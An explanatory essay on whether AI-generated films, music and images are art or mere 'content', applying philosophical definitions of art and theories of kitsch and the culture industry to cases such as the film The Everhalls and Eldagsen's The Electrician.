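# Whether AI-generated films, music and writing are art or content

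## What is being asked, and of which works

Generative AI models are computer programs that turn a short instruction, the prompt, into a story, a picture, a song or a few seconds of film. They are cheap to use, and people now publish the results in very large numbers. Critics, artists, companies and audiences disagree about these results. Some hold that at least the best are art. Others say they are only content, meaning interchangeable material that fills a feed or playlist, or slop, a hostile word for low-quality generated material made in quantity.

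In the first days of December 2026, the disagreement centred on *The Everhalls*, a two-minute film. Phillipson (2026), in *The bizarre true story behind that trippy AI film*, traced it to Dev Walker, an experimental filmmaker and musician who posts as Glumlot. In the film, figures in orange robes come out of a giant head to guide a wandering wizard, who hands over his "light" to get home and then travels through a series of even stranger places. It looks like a 1970s psychedelic film, and it won over some people who normally dislike AI video. One X user wrote that "even the anti-AI people are struggling to hate it".

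### Four questions in one argument

*This Specific AI Video Is Tearing Society Apart* (Landymore, 2026) collects replies from both camps, and most of the writers were not answering one another.

One admirer cited the film against the claim that "AI can never be art", which is about whether AI work can be art at all. Someone else, who liked the video and wanted to defend AI art, still criticized its merit, calling it "hyper-stimulating mimicry without substance" and saying it fell apart under analysis. Another critic objected to the lack of an author, writing that weird art grips people because the artist had a vision or something to say, and found "nothing beneath the slop" here. The viral reply "Which movie did AI steal this aesthetic from?" concerns the filmmakers whose work went into the model.

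There are four questions: whether the film is an artwork, whether it is any good, who its author is, and how the spread of such films affects other makers. Answering one usually leaves the others open. The clip in Euronews' *'Pure garbage': Elon Musk’s AI-generated 'The Odyssey' clip ridiculed online* (2026) was called "pure garbage", which is a judgment of its merit and leaves open whether it is art. Lang (2026) reported in *AI Account Rips Off Animated Short To Promote Filmmaking Classes* that a 30-second generated knockoff of Patricio Plaza's hand-drawn 2008 short drew millions of views. Plaza would have a grievance even if the knockoff were beautiful.

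The questions of authorship and merit are connected, though, because someone who thinks a film's worth lies in what its maker meant will want to know about the author before judging the merit. The two camps did disagree directly about authorship, since one admirer insisted that *The Everhalls* "could not have been made without high deliberation". Neither side offered evidence of how Walker worked. Walker says that most of his videos stem from dreams and experiences, and that the flying bodies in them come from lucid dreams in which he gets around by flying. That is decent evidence that a person had something in mind, but it doesn't show that a viewer can find it in the film, which is what the critic cared about.

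### Two senses of "art"

Much of the disagreement over whether these works are art or content comes from the word "art" itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* credits the philosopher George Dickie with separating a descriptive use of the word from an evaluative one in 1969. Archaeologists who report finding tools, clothes and artworks are using the word descriptively, to classify objects, and art in this sense can be good or bad. The evaluative use is praise for work that has the merit people look for in art, as when a child tells a parent that the couscous is a real artwork.

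The classifying sense must include bad work, because critics often complain of bad plays and kitsch songs without doubting that they are artworks. *Evaluative And Classificatory Uses Of The Expression “Work Of Art”* gives the example of the poet William McGonagall, who had no ear for rhythm or rhyme. His verses are dreadful, but they are clearly poems, and that is enough for them to count as works of art.

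Some philosophers reject the split between classifying something as art and evaluating it. R. G. Collingwood held that defining a kind of thing already means defining a good thing of that kind, so a "bad work of art" is really a failed attempt at one. Cyril Barrett held the milder view that calling something art grants it some merit, even if its defects outweigh that merit. M. W. Rowe argued in 1991 that "art" works like "tin-opener", a word that applies only to things that open tins. The paper's reply to Rowe is that a broken tin-opener is still a tin-opener, because it would open tins if it worked properly. Likewise, a film can be art even if it fails at everything people go to art for.

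The reply is persuasive, at least for anyone who has to sort and judge works for a living. A juror who marks a film down for being empty has already accepted that it is a film. The classifying sense does have a minimum standard, though. In the encyclopedia's example, someone who has never touched a violin and tries to play a sonata produces no piece of music at all, not even a bad one. *The Everhalls* meets that standard, even if Landymore found the plot nonsensical.

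Separating the two senses resolves much of the December argument. The admirer was probably using "art" to classify the film. The critic who compared the film to kitsch, and warned that it is easy to mistake aesthetics for art, was using the word as a term of praise, so both could be right. Whether generated works meet a particular philosophical definition of art is a separate and harder question.

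"Content" belongs on yet another scale, whatever the word's history, because it describes how somebody treats a work, as one unit of supply among many. According to 404 Media's *I Went to the Premiere of TCL's First Commercially Streaming AI Movies*, the television maker TCL set up a studio to make AI-generated films for TCL+, its free service, which runs on targeted advertising. Its executives told the premiere audience that viewers of the service tend not to change the channel. A film commissioned on those terms is content, but one of the first five could still be good, and the people at the premiere were watching them as films.

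In *Why the backlash against ‘soulless’ AI movies misses the point* (The Straits Times, 2026), Phillip Lim treats "art" and "content" as opposing categories. Lim argues that AI-generated content has its place, but that a story needs a point of view that gives each image a purpose to count as cinema. This makes "cinema" a term of praise. A film doesn't need a point of view to be a film, and having one doesn't prevent it from being used as filler between advertisements.

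### How a model produces a work

A model begins as a large set of numbers. Engineers run a huge amount of human work through it, and a training program adjusts the numbers to make the model better at one narrow task. For text, the task is to predict the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) from the words so far.

To write a story, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, starting from the prompt. Suppose the text has reached "She opened the", and the model gives "door" a probability of 50 per cent, "letter" 30 and "grave" 20. The software draws one word at those odds, adds it to the text and repeats. A real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of word fragments, but the procedure is the same. A setting called temperature changes the odds. At a temperature of one half, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent,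 so "door" rises to about 66 per cent and "grave" falls to about 11. The prose becomes less predictable and odder as the temperature rises. Since nearly every word is drawn at random, the same prompt run twice will usually produce two different stories.

Most picture models work by removing noise. During training, software adds random speckle to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure speckle and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the prompt. A different starting speckle gives a different picture. Video models generally remove speckle from a whole run of frames together, which helps a figure keep its shape as it moves. A video model usually produces a shot, so a person or another program still has to assemble the shots into a film. Music models use one of these methods on compressed sound.

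This bears on the charge of theft, which Alice Helliwell, a philosopher who works on AI art, took up in a 2023 blog roundtable by Avdeeff, Benn and colleagues. She wrote that image models of this type do not keep the works they trained on and cannot "collage" them, though they can memorise a picture that appears repeatedly in their training data. So there is probably no single movie to name for the X user who asked which one lost its aesthetic to *The Everhalls*. Training picks up patterns such as a look common to many films. How the models work does not settle whether taking such a look without asking is fair to other makers.

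They do show what a person can contribute. One prompt could produce a vast number of works, and the model returns one. Helliwell also warned that a system will broadly reproduce the kinds of thing in its training data unless its designers built it for variety. A person who wants something else has to reword the prompt, generate again, choose among the results, cut them or make parts by hand.

### A ladder of human involvement

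People use "AI art" both for the result of a single prompt typed into an image model and for the output of a system that an artist trained on carefully chosen work. Helliwell rightly thought this broad usage unhelpful. Four levels are enough to start distinguishing these works.

1. Unselected output: a person writes a prompt and uses whatever comes back. In November 2026 a passenger in Rome, Tobin Stone, got into an Uber whose driver put on an AI song about driving Stone to his hotel, with both names in it. Kirk (2026), in *AI Music Is Not Art*, guessed that the driver had a few minutes to make it, and admitted to something like awe. If the driver played the first version that came out, the song belongs on this rung.
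2. Prompted and selected output: a person words the prompt with some care, looks at several results and keeps the best. Lindsay Brainard, another philosopher in the roundtable, asked the image model DALL-E 2 for birds enjoying an art museum in comic-book style and published two of its pictures. Someone who generates two hundred pictures and keeps two is on the same rung but has chosen a good deal more.
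3. Output edited over many rounds: a person keeps changing the work and sending parts of it back through the model. Heer (2026), in *The Work of Art in the Age of Infinite Production*, watched Paul Freeman do this during a ten-week residency at Calgary's Central Library. Freeman starts from a small image, divides it into four and expands each part step by step, generating variation after variation of a landscape full of insects. In the 1990s he built wall-sized collages in much the same way with a photocopier.
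4. Human work with generated parts: people make the work and use a model for some of it. David Fincher, who is using AI in *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*, is the best-known current example.

Works on the lower three rungs are generated works, because a model produced their finished form, and those on the top rung are assisted works. The line between the two is not always clear, because one film can have layers on different rungs. shots' *American Haiku's Awful Dreams is the stuff of nightmares* describes a short film that began in 2010 with a blank-verse poem and a recording of the actor John Hurt, was shelved, and was revived in 2026 as an experiment in generative filmmaking. Its pictures are generated, but its words and voice are human work. Taranczewski, in *THE HUM Production Info*, lists separate models for the stills, video and voices of a seven-minute mockumentary, and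 takes credit for the writing, editing and music.

The short film Leckie describes in *Even After (Prelude)* is a harder case. Leckie painted the base images for many of the shots by hand on a computer, used a model to make them look like photographs, trained a small model on the results to produce further shots, and animated everything with AI video tools. Leckie also made the music. In WILDsound's *Even After (Prelude) film, reactions Experimental/Music Festival (interview)*, Leckie says the core production took about six months, after nearly two years spent exploring the tools. The pictures are generated by the definition above, but Leckie composed many of them before using a model. A judge does better to place each layer separately than to look for one rung for the whole film.

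*The Everhalls* is hard to classify because neither Phillipson nor Landymore describes how Walker got its shots. A two-minute film with a recurring wizard probably took many shots and a good deal of choosing.

### Who has to judge, and in what order

Festival and prize juries decide whether a generated work may compete and then whether it deserves to win. Editors and curators decide whether to publish or show it under their name. Audiences decide whether to keep watching, and Walker seems happy to leave the judgment to them. He told an interviewer that people can love generative film or hate it, and that "both responses are valid".

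Copyright offices consider authorship, not merit. US law protects a film only where a human supplied enough creative control, selection or modification, and purely machine-made output falls into the public domain, according to Indie Shorts Mag's *Who Owns an AI-Generated Film?* (2026). This test roughly follows the ladder.

Platforms receive more uploads than any staff could watch, so they leave much of the decision-making about ownership, promotion and payment to software. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a case where this went badly wrong. Media Nov Records, a company that fills YouTube with generated loop videos, claimed to own Samantha Shokin's recording of a nineteenth-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube's automated system took her video down, put a strike on her channel and rejected both her appeals. The company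 dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a reporter, and nobody involved had asked whether the loops or the song were any good.

Someone who has to reach a verdict can sensibly start by asking whether the work meets a definition of art and what calling it content would add, because people on both sides expect too much from these questions of category. The next questions are how much the person behind the work chose and whether anyone means something by the result. Merit is easier to judge after that, because the judge knows what there is to find. How people use the work, with attention or in the background, is also relevant to merit. The effects on the market and on other makers come later because they depend mostly on quantity, which can't be judged from a single work. The rules of awards bodies, copyright offices and platforms come last because each covers only some of these questions.

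## Does the work meet a definition of art?

Philosophers have never agreed on a definition of art. Six definitions, written between 1897 and 2000, cover most of the positions people take when they argue about AI-generated work. They are easiest to compare by applying them to particular cases, so it helps to have two pictures in mind.

In one imaginary case, a website manager needs a picture to go above an article on seaside holidays, types "lighthouse at dusk" into an image model and pastes in the first result. The manager only wants to fill the space and doesn't compare the picture with any others.

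The other example is real. *The Electrician* is a black-and-white image of two women that looks like a photograph. Boris Eldagsen made it with DALL-E 2, refining his prompt as he went, and entered it in the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards. It won, and he refused the prize, saying he had wanted to see whether the competition could spot an AI image. Sofie Vlaad uses it as the main test case in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a doctoral thesis in philosophy.

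### Six definitions

The Russian novelist Leo Tolstoy wrote the oldest of the six definitions in 1897. He defined art as a human activity in which someone consciously "hands on to others feelings he has lived through", using outward signs such as lines, colours or sounds, and other people catch those feelings. His example is a boy who has met a wolf and tells the story so well that his listeners feel his fear. The story would still be art if the boy had invented the meeting, as long as he had really been afraid of wolves. A man whose involuntary yawn makes others yawn has not made art, because he wasn't trying to share anything.

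Arthur Danto, a philosopher and art critic, began his definition of art with Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes*, which he saw in a New York gallery in 1964. They looked exactly like supermarket cartons, so whatever made them art could not be visible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2024 entry on defining art breaks Danto's definition into four conditions. The work has a subject. It projects some attitude or point of view about that subject. It does this through a figure of speech or its visual equivalent, usually a metaphor, which leaves the audience something to fill in. Both the work and any interpretation of it depend on a background of art history.

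George Dickie based his definition on institutions instead. In 1969 he defined an artwork as an artefact on which some society, or part of one, has conferred the status of "candidate for appreciation". By 1984 he had replaced this with "an artifact of a kind created to be presented to an artworld public". The artworld here means all the systems through which artists present work, and a public is a group of people prepared, to some degree, to understand what they are shown. Dickie defined artist, artwork and artworld through one another, and critics have objected to this circularity ever since.

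Monroe Beardsley (1982) gave two ways for a thing to qualify as art. Someone may have arranged it intending it to be able to give people an experience with a "marked aesthetic character", by which he meant a complete, unified and intense experience of how something appears. Or it may belong to a type of thing that people typically make with that intention.

Jerrold Levinson (1989) defines art by its link to the art of the past. An artwork is a thing that somebody has "seriously intended for regard-as-a-work-of-art", meaning regard in any way that was correct for earlier artworks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Mowgli, the boy from *The Jungle Book*, carving a coloured stone for the panther Bagheera to admire. Mowgli has never heard of art, but he wants Bagheera to look at the stone the way sculptors have always wanted people to look at their work, so the stone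 is art under this definition.

Berys Gaut (2000) thought no single condition would ever work, and listed ten things that count towards being art:

1. it has positive aesthetic qualities;
2. it expresses emotion;
3. it challenges the intellect;
4. it is formally complex and coherent;
5. it can convey complex meanings;
6. it shows an individual point of view;
7. it is original;
8. it took a high degree of skill;
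9. it belongs to an established art form;
10. somebody intended to make an artwork.

None of the ten is necessary. A work has to meet enough of them, and Gaut set no pass mark.

### The verdicts

| Definition | What decides it | The lighthouse | *The Electrician* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolstoy | A feeling the maker had and others catch | No | Only if it passes on a feeling Eldagsen had |
| Danto | A point of view on a subject, read against art history | No | Yes |
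| Dickie | The kind of thing it is (1984), or a status someone confers (1969) | Arguable; yes if a gallery adopts it | Yes |
| Beardsley | The maker's aim, or the type of thing | Yes, if the type is "pictures" | Yes |
| Levinson | How someone meant people to regard it | No | Yes |
| Gaut | How many of ten criteria it meets | Probably not | Yes |

The lighthouse picture fails Tolstoy's, Danto's and Levinson's definitions because all three require somebody to have felt or meant something. Tolstoy requires the maker to pass on a feeling, and although the picture might calm a reader, the manager had no calm to pass on. Danto requires a work to take a view of its subject, and the picture shows a lighthouse without taking any view of lighthouses. Levinson requires the maker to intend the work to be looked at as people look at art, and the manager never intended that. If the manager had liked the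 picture and posted it online for other people to admire, the same picture could have met Levinson's definition.

Beardsley's and Dickie's definitions could include the lighthouse picture despite the missing intention. People typically make pictures of the sea at dusk for others to enjoy looking at, so the picture qualifies under Beardsley's clause about types even though the manager didn't care. If its type is "web page filler", it doesn't qualify, and the definition doesn't settle which description is right. Dickie's phrase "of a kind" raises the same difficulty. His 1969 definition is broader. He discussed paintings by chimpanzees, which would be scientific specimens in a primatologist's study but would have a claim to be art in a gallery. Under that definition, a curator could make the lighthouse picture art by hanging it in a show about throwaway images, and the Internet Encyclopedia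 of Philosophy includes music made by AI among the things that can become art this way.

The lighthouse is probably pleasant to look at and coherent, and it belongs to an established form, so it meets three of Gaut's ten criteria. Some philosophy papers meet four, because they are challenging, complex, rich in meaning and individual, but people don't generally call them artworks. Three therefore seems too few, but Gaut sets no minimum, so this is a judgment that can't be proved.

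*The Electrician* meets these definitions much more easily. Eldagsen submitted an image that passes for a photograph to see if photography judges would notice. The work is about photography and expresses an attitude to it, and viewers need to know something of photography's history to follow the point, which is enough for Danto. Entering it in a photography competition invited people to look at it as they look at other photographs, which satisfies Levinson's definition, and makes an aesthetic aim likely enough for Beardsley's. Someone could object that a stunt isn't a serious intention, but Eldagsen went on to champion such images as a new art form, "promptography". The picture also meets most of Gaut's criteria, though skill is the obvious one to dispute.

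Tolstoy's definition is the difficult case. According to Vlaad, Eldagsen wanted to start a conversation about art, and a wish to start a conversation is not the sort of feeling that viewers catch from a picture. Tolstoy doesn't require the maker to produce the outward signs by hand, so a grieving person who went through fifty generated pictures to find the one that made a friend feel the same grief would meet his definition.

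### Passing is not praise

Under most of these definitions, whether a picture is art doesn't depend on whether it is good. Dickie compared giving something the status his definition requires to nominating someone for alderman, and a nominee can lose. Beardsley's and Levinson's definitions depend on what someone intended, and people often intend to make something good but make something dull. In the roundtable by Avdeeff and colleagues, the philosopher Steffen Steinert similarly separates the two questions. He thinks using AI probably doesn't change whether a picture is art but makes it much less of an achievement.

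Tolstoy is again the exception, because he held that the degree of infection is "the sole measure of excellence in art", leaving aside whether the feelings are worth having. By his standard, any work that passes his test has some merit, and one that infects its audience strongly has a lot. Gaut's list also includes terms of praise, namely skill and positive aesthetic qualities, but a work can qualify without either.

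### What Vlaad's thesis argues

Vlaad tested *The Electrician* against three groups of theories, following a scheme by the philosopher Dominic Lopes. Some theories define art by the features a work displays. Vlaad uses Paul Ziff's 1953 list of seven features and finds that the picture clearly has four, but that there are doubts about its maker's skill and care, the intention behind it and whether it has a subject. Other theories, including Dickie's and Levinson's, define art by its origins. Vlaad argues that the picture meets these definitions because Eldagsen presented it to judges and because it has precedents in art made by semi-independent processes, such as the music John Cage composed with chance operations.

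Lopes's own theory, the simplest, is that a thing is a work of art if it belongs to one of the arts, so a poem is art because poetry is an art. Vlaad counts *The Electrician* as computer-generated art, a category that Margaret Boden and Ernest Edmonds described in 2009, and concludes that it is art on this theory too.

Lopes's rule will appeal to anyone who works with films or songs, since a generated song is a piece of music whatever its faults. But it is also the least demanding of these theories. The lighthouse passes as easily as *The Electrician*, and the rule doesn't help with a work in a form that nobody recognizes yet. Vlaad's choice of category is another problem, because Boden and Edmonds reserved it for work that a program makes with little or no human interference. Vlaad compares Eldagsen to a homeowner who picks the paint colours while contractors build the house. The less Eldagsen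 did, the harder it is to say that he gave the picture a meaning, as Danto requires. What Vlaad calls a small case study supports the modest conclusion that some AI-generated images count as artworks under theories that philosophers take seriously.

Vlaad is far less generous about quality. The next chapter, "AI Art is (Mostly) Bad", is about what the philosopher Ted Nannicelli calls mass AI-art, the pictures that untrained people make with public image generators and very little effort. Nannicelli argued in 2025 that these pictures are not art, for two reasons that Vlaad rejects.

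One of Nannicelli's reasons is that people enjoy such pictures as they enjoy scenery, purely for how they look. Vlaad replies that the prompt is part of a picture's history and changes how people read it. The caption "9/11 gender reveal", for example, turns a picture into a tasteless joke, or perhaps a satire on extravagant parties. Nannicelli's other reason is that an image generator is like a Polaroid camera, a consumer gadget whose users press a button with no intention of making art. Vlaad points out that Warhol exhibited Polaroids, that companies sell image generators as a way for everyone to make art, and that many users call themselves AI artists. That is a good answer for those users, but not for the lighthouse, whose maker had no such ambition.

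Vlaad thinks mass AI-art is bad art, arguing that a work's history contributes to its overall value, much as people think less of a film if they learn that animals suffered during the shoot. On this view, a lazy one-line prompt from someone who doesn't understand the tool makes the picture worse. Vlaad cites studies in which people rated images lower when they knew AI had made them.

This argument is weaker than the one about classification. Vlaad admits that the lower ratings could come from prejudice against AI, and the studies fit that explanation equally well. A careless prompt can also produce a striking picture, and the thesis doesn't show that the carelessness must matter more than how the picture looks.

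Vlaad also praises some AI art, such as *Blonde Braids Study II*, which Minnie Atairu made by asking the image model Midjourney for Black identical twins with blonde braids. The model returned two figures with what look like golden ribbons for hair, and Atairu used the failure to show what was missing from the training data. Vlaad argues that this kind of mismatch between request and result is an aesthetic quality that only AI art can have.

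### Cascales on Danto

The philosopher Raquel Cascales also drew on Danto but reached a different conclusion. In *Art, Aesthetics, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a journal issue edited by Natalia Anna Michna, Cascales argued that AI is not creating art.

Danto held that interpretation turns an object into an artwork. Cascales argues that this doesn't allow viewers to make a model's output art just by interpreting it. For Danto, he says, an interpretation has to find a meaning that someone put there, and a correct one agrees with what the artist intended. A model has no intentions, so viewers who find a meaning in its output alone are projecting one onto it.

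Adam Linson, a computing researcher and musician who contributed to the roundtable, gives a supporting example. Warhol said he had lived on Campbell's soup for years, which can shape how people understand his *Campbell's Soup Cans*. If an AI system had produced an identical picture, nobody could read hunger or survival into it in the same way.

Cascales's argument works against calling the model an artist, and it rules out the lighthouse as art. It doesn't apply to *The Electrician*, because there a person had something to convey. Cascales's own comparison with photography supports this distinction, because surveillance cameras record all day without making art, and a photograph becomes art when there is a photographer. But Cascales considers only the programmer, the model or both as possible authors of an AI-generated work, and leaves out the best candidate, the person who wrote the prompt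 and picked the image.

### Are the definitions too permissive?

Someone who dislikes this conclusion can reasonably reply that definitions broad enough to include a chimpanzee's painting would also include an AI picture, so meeting them proves very little. In 1980, Richard Wollheim turned this sort of complaint into a dilemma for institutional theories such as Dickie's. If the people of the artworld have reasons for treating something as art, those reasons make it art and the institution adds nothing. If they have no reasons, their decision is arbitrary and nobody has to respect it.

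The judges who awarded *The Electrician* a Sony prize presumably had reasons for choosing it, but they believed it was a photograph. If their reasons still hold for an AI-generated image, the picture was already art before the jury saw it. If they don't, a prize given by mistake can't have made it art. Either way, Vlaad's claim that the picture qualifies because judges received it as a work of art is vulnerable.

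The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the artworld's reasons for calling things art have nothing in common, it is puzzling why art would be worth caring about. A definition permissive enough to include every picture a model returns would make that puzzle worse.

Still, Wollheim's dilemma weakens only definitions that let an institution decide what is art. It doesn't affect Danto's definition, Levinson's, or Beardsley's clause about the maker's aim, and *The Electrician* meets all three. But the lighthouse can no longer become art just because a curator hangs it. So a judge who wants a stricter rule can require a human intention, and will still have to accept a good deal of generated work as art.

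Ordinary usage seems fairly permissive as well. Cascales cites a 2022 study by Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė and Markus Kneer, in which people were about as willing to call a painting art when a robot made it as when a human did. They were much less willing to call the robots artists.

### Two common mistakes

With six definitions available, people can decide whether a work is art and then pick the definition that supports their verdict. Someone who hates generated songs can quote Tolstoy, and someone who sells them can quote Dickie. Jurors can check themselves and each other for this by applying the same definition to human work and seeing whether the result is acceptable. Edgar Allan Poe claimed to have composed "The Raven" as methodically as a mathematical problem, without working from any feeling. If he was telling the truth, anyone who uses Tolstoy's definition against a song generator should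 be prepared to exclude "The Raven" too. Anyone who relies on Dickie's 1969 version has to accept a child's paint-dipped tie as art once a museum curator exhibits it.

Danto and Beardsley both kept their definitions even though these led to similar conclusions that most people would reject. In 1964 Danto was willing to deny that the cave paintings at Lascaux were art, because their makers knew nothing of an artworld. Beardsley denied that Marcel Duchamp's "ready-mades", ordinary objects such as a bottle rack that Duchamp presented as art, were artworks.

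It is also a mistake to hear "not art" as an insult. Sunsets and mathematical proofs can be beautiful without being artworks. The dispute between Nannicelli and Vlaad shows that whether something is art is a separate question from whether it is good. Nannicelli denies that mass AI-art is art but allows that it gives people aesthetic experiences and may have aesthetic value, as a landscape does. Vlaad insists that it is art but thinks it is bad.

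## What it means to call a work content

Calling a work "content" is usually an insult, at least among people who care about films, music or books, whereas saying it is not art need not be. The word once implied almost the opposite. Critics distinguished a work's content, what it was about and what it conveyed, from its form, and to argue over the content was to take the work seriously. Hromack, who ran digital media at the Whitney Museum in New York, gave two examples in *Another 'C' Word* in 2015. The art historian Erwin Panofsky carefully separated the meaning of a picture from its form in 1939, and the painter Ben Shahn held that even a picture whose content is only its paint "has that much content". Hromack complained that by 2015, before anyone could generate a film from a prompt, the word indicated "everything, all at once" and editors had become content managers.

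### How a neutral word became a complaint

Media companies first used "content" neutrally, for whatever they put into a container. Eichhorn's (2022) short history of the industry, *Content*, goes back to John P. Noon, who trademarked the word in 1991 for a planned magazine about getting material into digital media. William Safire and Steven Brill did not use it as an insult in 1998 either. Safire devoted a *New York Times* column to the word and called it "hot, buzzworthy and finger-snappingly with-it". That summer Brill told readers of a new magazine, Brill's Content (1998), that he had dropped its original title, *Content*, because the word was so generic that keeping it risked a lawsuit.

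Until the early 2000s, someone who ran a website had to find advertisers and sell them space, much as a newspaper did. Google launched AdSense in 2004, according to Eichhorn. It automatically placed advertisements on any site that had some material on it, so a site with more material could earn more. Suppose a hasty page earns fifty cents a month, and an excellent article that takes a week to write earns five dollars a month. Fifty hasty pages written in the same week would earn twenty-five dollars a month. Better search engines added another incentive, and people began writing pages solely to rank high in the results. New hiring sites let website owners recruit cheap writers in bulk.

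Eichhorn's best-known example is the "Instagram egg", a stock photograph of a brown egg on a white background. An account posted it in early 2019 only to make it the most-liked image on Instagram, and by March it had more than 50 million likes. Eichhorn argues that it could just as well have been a kitten, a blender or a hockey stick. Content can inform people or tell them a story, but it doesn't have to, and the egg circulated "solely for the purpose of circulating". She takes the idea from the political scientist Jodi Dean, who wrote that online it no longer matters what a message contains or whether anyone receives it, only that it adds to what is circulating.

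The egg isn't quite as empty as Eichhorn makes out. People who liked it were joining in a joke about records, and the joke needed a dull picture to work. But her general description fits a great deal of what people post, and it doesn't depend on the quality of the picture.

The director Martin Scorsese made the complaint famous in *Il Maestro* (Scorsese, 2021), an essay on Federico Fellini. He wrote that as recently as fifteen years earlier, people used "content" only in serious discussion of cinema, in contrast to "form". Then the people who took over media companies made it "a business term for all moving images", covering a David Lean film, a cat video, a Super Bowl commercial and a superhero sequel. Scorsese admitted that streaming had been good for filmmakers, himself included. But he objected to the "level playing field", on which software recommends the next film by subject or genre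 and treats the viewer "as a consumer and nothing else". His remedy was curation, in which people share the films they love.

### The older theories behind it

Complaints about formulaic work are much older than the web. In *The Principles of Art* (1938), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood distinguished art from craft by how the maker works. A craftsman knows what he wants before he begins, as a joiner does when he plans a table, chooses the wood and builds it. An artist, for Collingwood, starts with a feeling he can't yet identify and finds out what it is by making the work. Someone who picks an emotion in advance and builds an object to produce it in other people is therefore practising a craft. If the audience wants the emotion only for the pleasure of having it, as readers of thrillers do, the result is amusement and not what he called "art proper".

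Anyone who asks a music model for a sad song is ordering amusement in Collingwood's sense, and so is a producer who asks a human songwriter for one. A person who generates version after version without knowing what they want until they hear it seems closer to Collingwood's artist than to his joiner. But recognizing a feeling in somebody else's tune is probably a less thorough way of working it out than composing a tune yourself.

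The American critic Clement Greenberg looked at the effect on the audience. In "Avant-Garde and Kitsch" (1939), he used "kitsch" for magazine covers, advertisements, popular fiction and Hollywood films, which he thought industry made for city people who had leisure but no training in serious art. He argued that kitsch turns effects discovered by serious artists into formulas. In his view, viewers have to reflect on a Picasso before they can take pleasure in it, but they can enjoy kitsch without that reflection.

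*Bizarre Love Triangle* (Grba, 2026) brings a similar charge against AI art, including Eldagsen's *The Electrician*, which Grba finds smoothly derived from earlier photography and "conceptually thin". That is a reasonable complaint about how the picture looks, but Grba gives no weight to the prank on the photography judges, to which Eldagsen gave most of his thought. Grba concedes that the line between art and kitsch is fuzzy and notes that artists have deliberately used kitsch since Dada.

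Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, German philosophers writing in exile in the 1940s, directed the complaint at the whole system rather than the single work. Their essay on the "culture industry" compared film, radio and magazine companies to factories whose products differ only on the surface. They wrote that a practised listener can guess from the first few notes how a hit song will continue. In the passages that Eichhorn quotes, they say that "the automated succession of standardized operations" stays with the audience, rather than any particular image. On this theory one clever film doesn't help much, because it still keeps people in the habit of consuming.

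Adorno and Horkheimer's theory is easy to extend to AI. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023) suggests that they might have seen generated images as feeding a mass-media industry that threatens "high arts". That is plausible, but they based the theory entirely on human studios, so their criticism applies to formulaic pictures whether people or AI make them.

Eichhorn thinks the content industry is not just this culture industry under another name. The films Adorno and Horkheimer despised, however trite, still entertained people and communicated something. The Instagram egg, in her view, is neither culture nor amusement, "or even an advertisement for eggs". Kitsch has to make people feel something to succeed, but content, in her sense, can succeed without doing so as long as its numbers go up.

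### Three tests

These arguments give a judge three questions to ask of any work:

1. **Replacement.** Could another item take its place without loss?
2. **Slot.** Did somebody make it to fill a space that had to be filled anyway?
3. **Reception.** Does it matter to whoever put it out that anyone takes it in, beyond being counted?

Whether a work is content depends on who it is for. To a streaming service that wants to keep its subscribers, *Lawrence of Arabia* and a decent crime series may be interchangeable. Someone who has waited all week to see *Lawrence of Arabia* won't accept a substitute. Scorsese was angry that films were being treated as interchangeable. Anyone who calls a work content should first say for whom it is replaceable.

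Stock photographs, which people were taking long before image models existed, meet nearly every criterion for content. A photographer shoots two colleagues shaking hands in a bright office and uploads the picture with a list of keywords. A designer with a gap in a brochure searches for "handshake", finds hundreds of similar pictures and takes one of the first. Almost any of the others would have done, and the photographer made the picture to fill gaps like this one. The photographer earns the same fee whether readers study the brochure or throw it away.

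The imaginary website manager who typed "lighthouse at dusk" into an image model had this need, and before 2022 would have used a stock photograph. The tests give the same answers for both pictures, so they can't depend on whether a machine made the picture. The Instagram egg, which Eichhorn treats as the essence of content, was a photograph that a person took.

Franchise sequels are a more mixed case. Studios often announce a sequel's release date before anyone has written the script, so the film is clearly filling a slot. But fans would notice if the studio released a different film that weekend. The studio also needs them to come, enjoy it and tell their friends, so reception matters a lot. A sequel is therefore content by the slot question but mostly not by the others. The answers change when the same film is one of several thousand titles on a subscription service and someone plays it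 while cooking.

Asking whether a work was made to fill a slot is the weakest of the three questions if a judge uses it alone. Bach wrote many of his cantatas in Leipzig because the church needed one for the coming Sunday, and Dickens wrote novels in monthly parts of a fixed length. The slots explain why those works were written when they were, but replacing a Bach cantata with another composer's would still have lost something. Asking whether a work could be replaced is more telling, but it is also the question people most easily answer from prejudice, by assuming that any generated song is interchangeable with any other. A fair check is to ask what would be lost if a human-made piece of the same kind took the work's place. For much mood music, which people choose to go with sleep or study, not much would be lost.

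### The defence of popular work

Collingwood, Greenberg and Adorno would together exclude from art most of the films and songs that people love. The philosopher Noël Carroll answered them in *A Philosophy of Mass Art* (1998). He defines a work of mass art as one that exists in many copies or showings, reaches people through a mass technology, and has a structure its makers chose so that the largest number of untrained people could follow it with the least effort, almost at first contact.

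Carroll denied that easy work makes its audience passive. Someone watching a thriller is guessing what will happen next, filling in what the film leaves out and judging the characters. Formulas aren't peculiar to commercial work either, since sonnets and Greek tragedies also follow them. A similar reply to Collingwood is that the director of a thriller knows in advance that the audience should feel suspense, but still has to work out the particular suspense of these people in this house, which can take as much discovery as writing a poem.

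In *Letter to Harper's* (Rosenbaum, 2021), a reply to Scorsese's essay, the critic Jonathan Rosenbaum took the viewer's side. He thought Scorsese had mistaken personal nostalgia for history, and pointed out that Scorsese, who lamented home viewing, had first seen Fellini's *La Strada* on television. In 1965 a New Yorker could see Jean-Luc Godard's *Alphaville* but not Godard's favourite film of that year, Yuliya Solntseva's *The Enchanted Desna*. By 2021 anybody could watch it on YouTube, free and with English subtitles. Rosenbaum wrote that Scorsese had to listen to the "content"-mongers but that he himself did not.

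This argument is right about the label, because viewers have no duty to adopt a company's word for its stock. It is less convincing about access. Rosenbaum had spent decades learning which films to look for, but viewers who have never heard of Solntseva mostly get what the software suggests, and Scorsese wanted curators for them.

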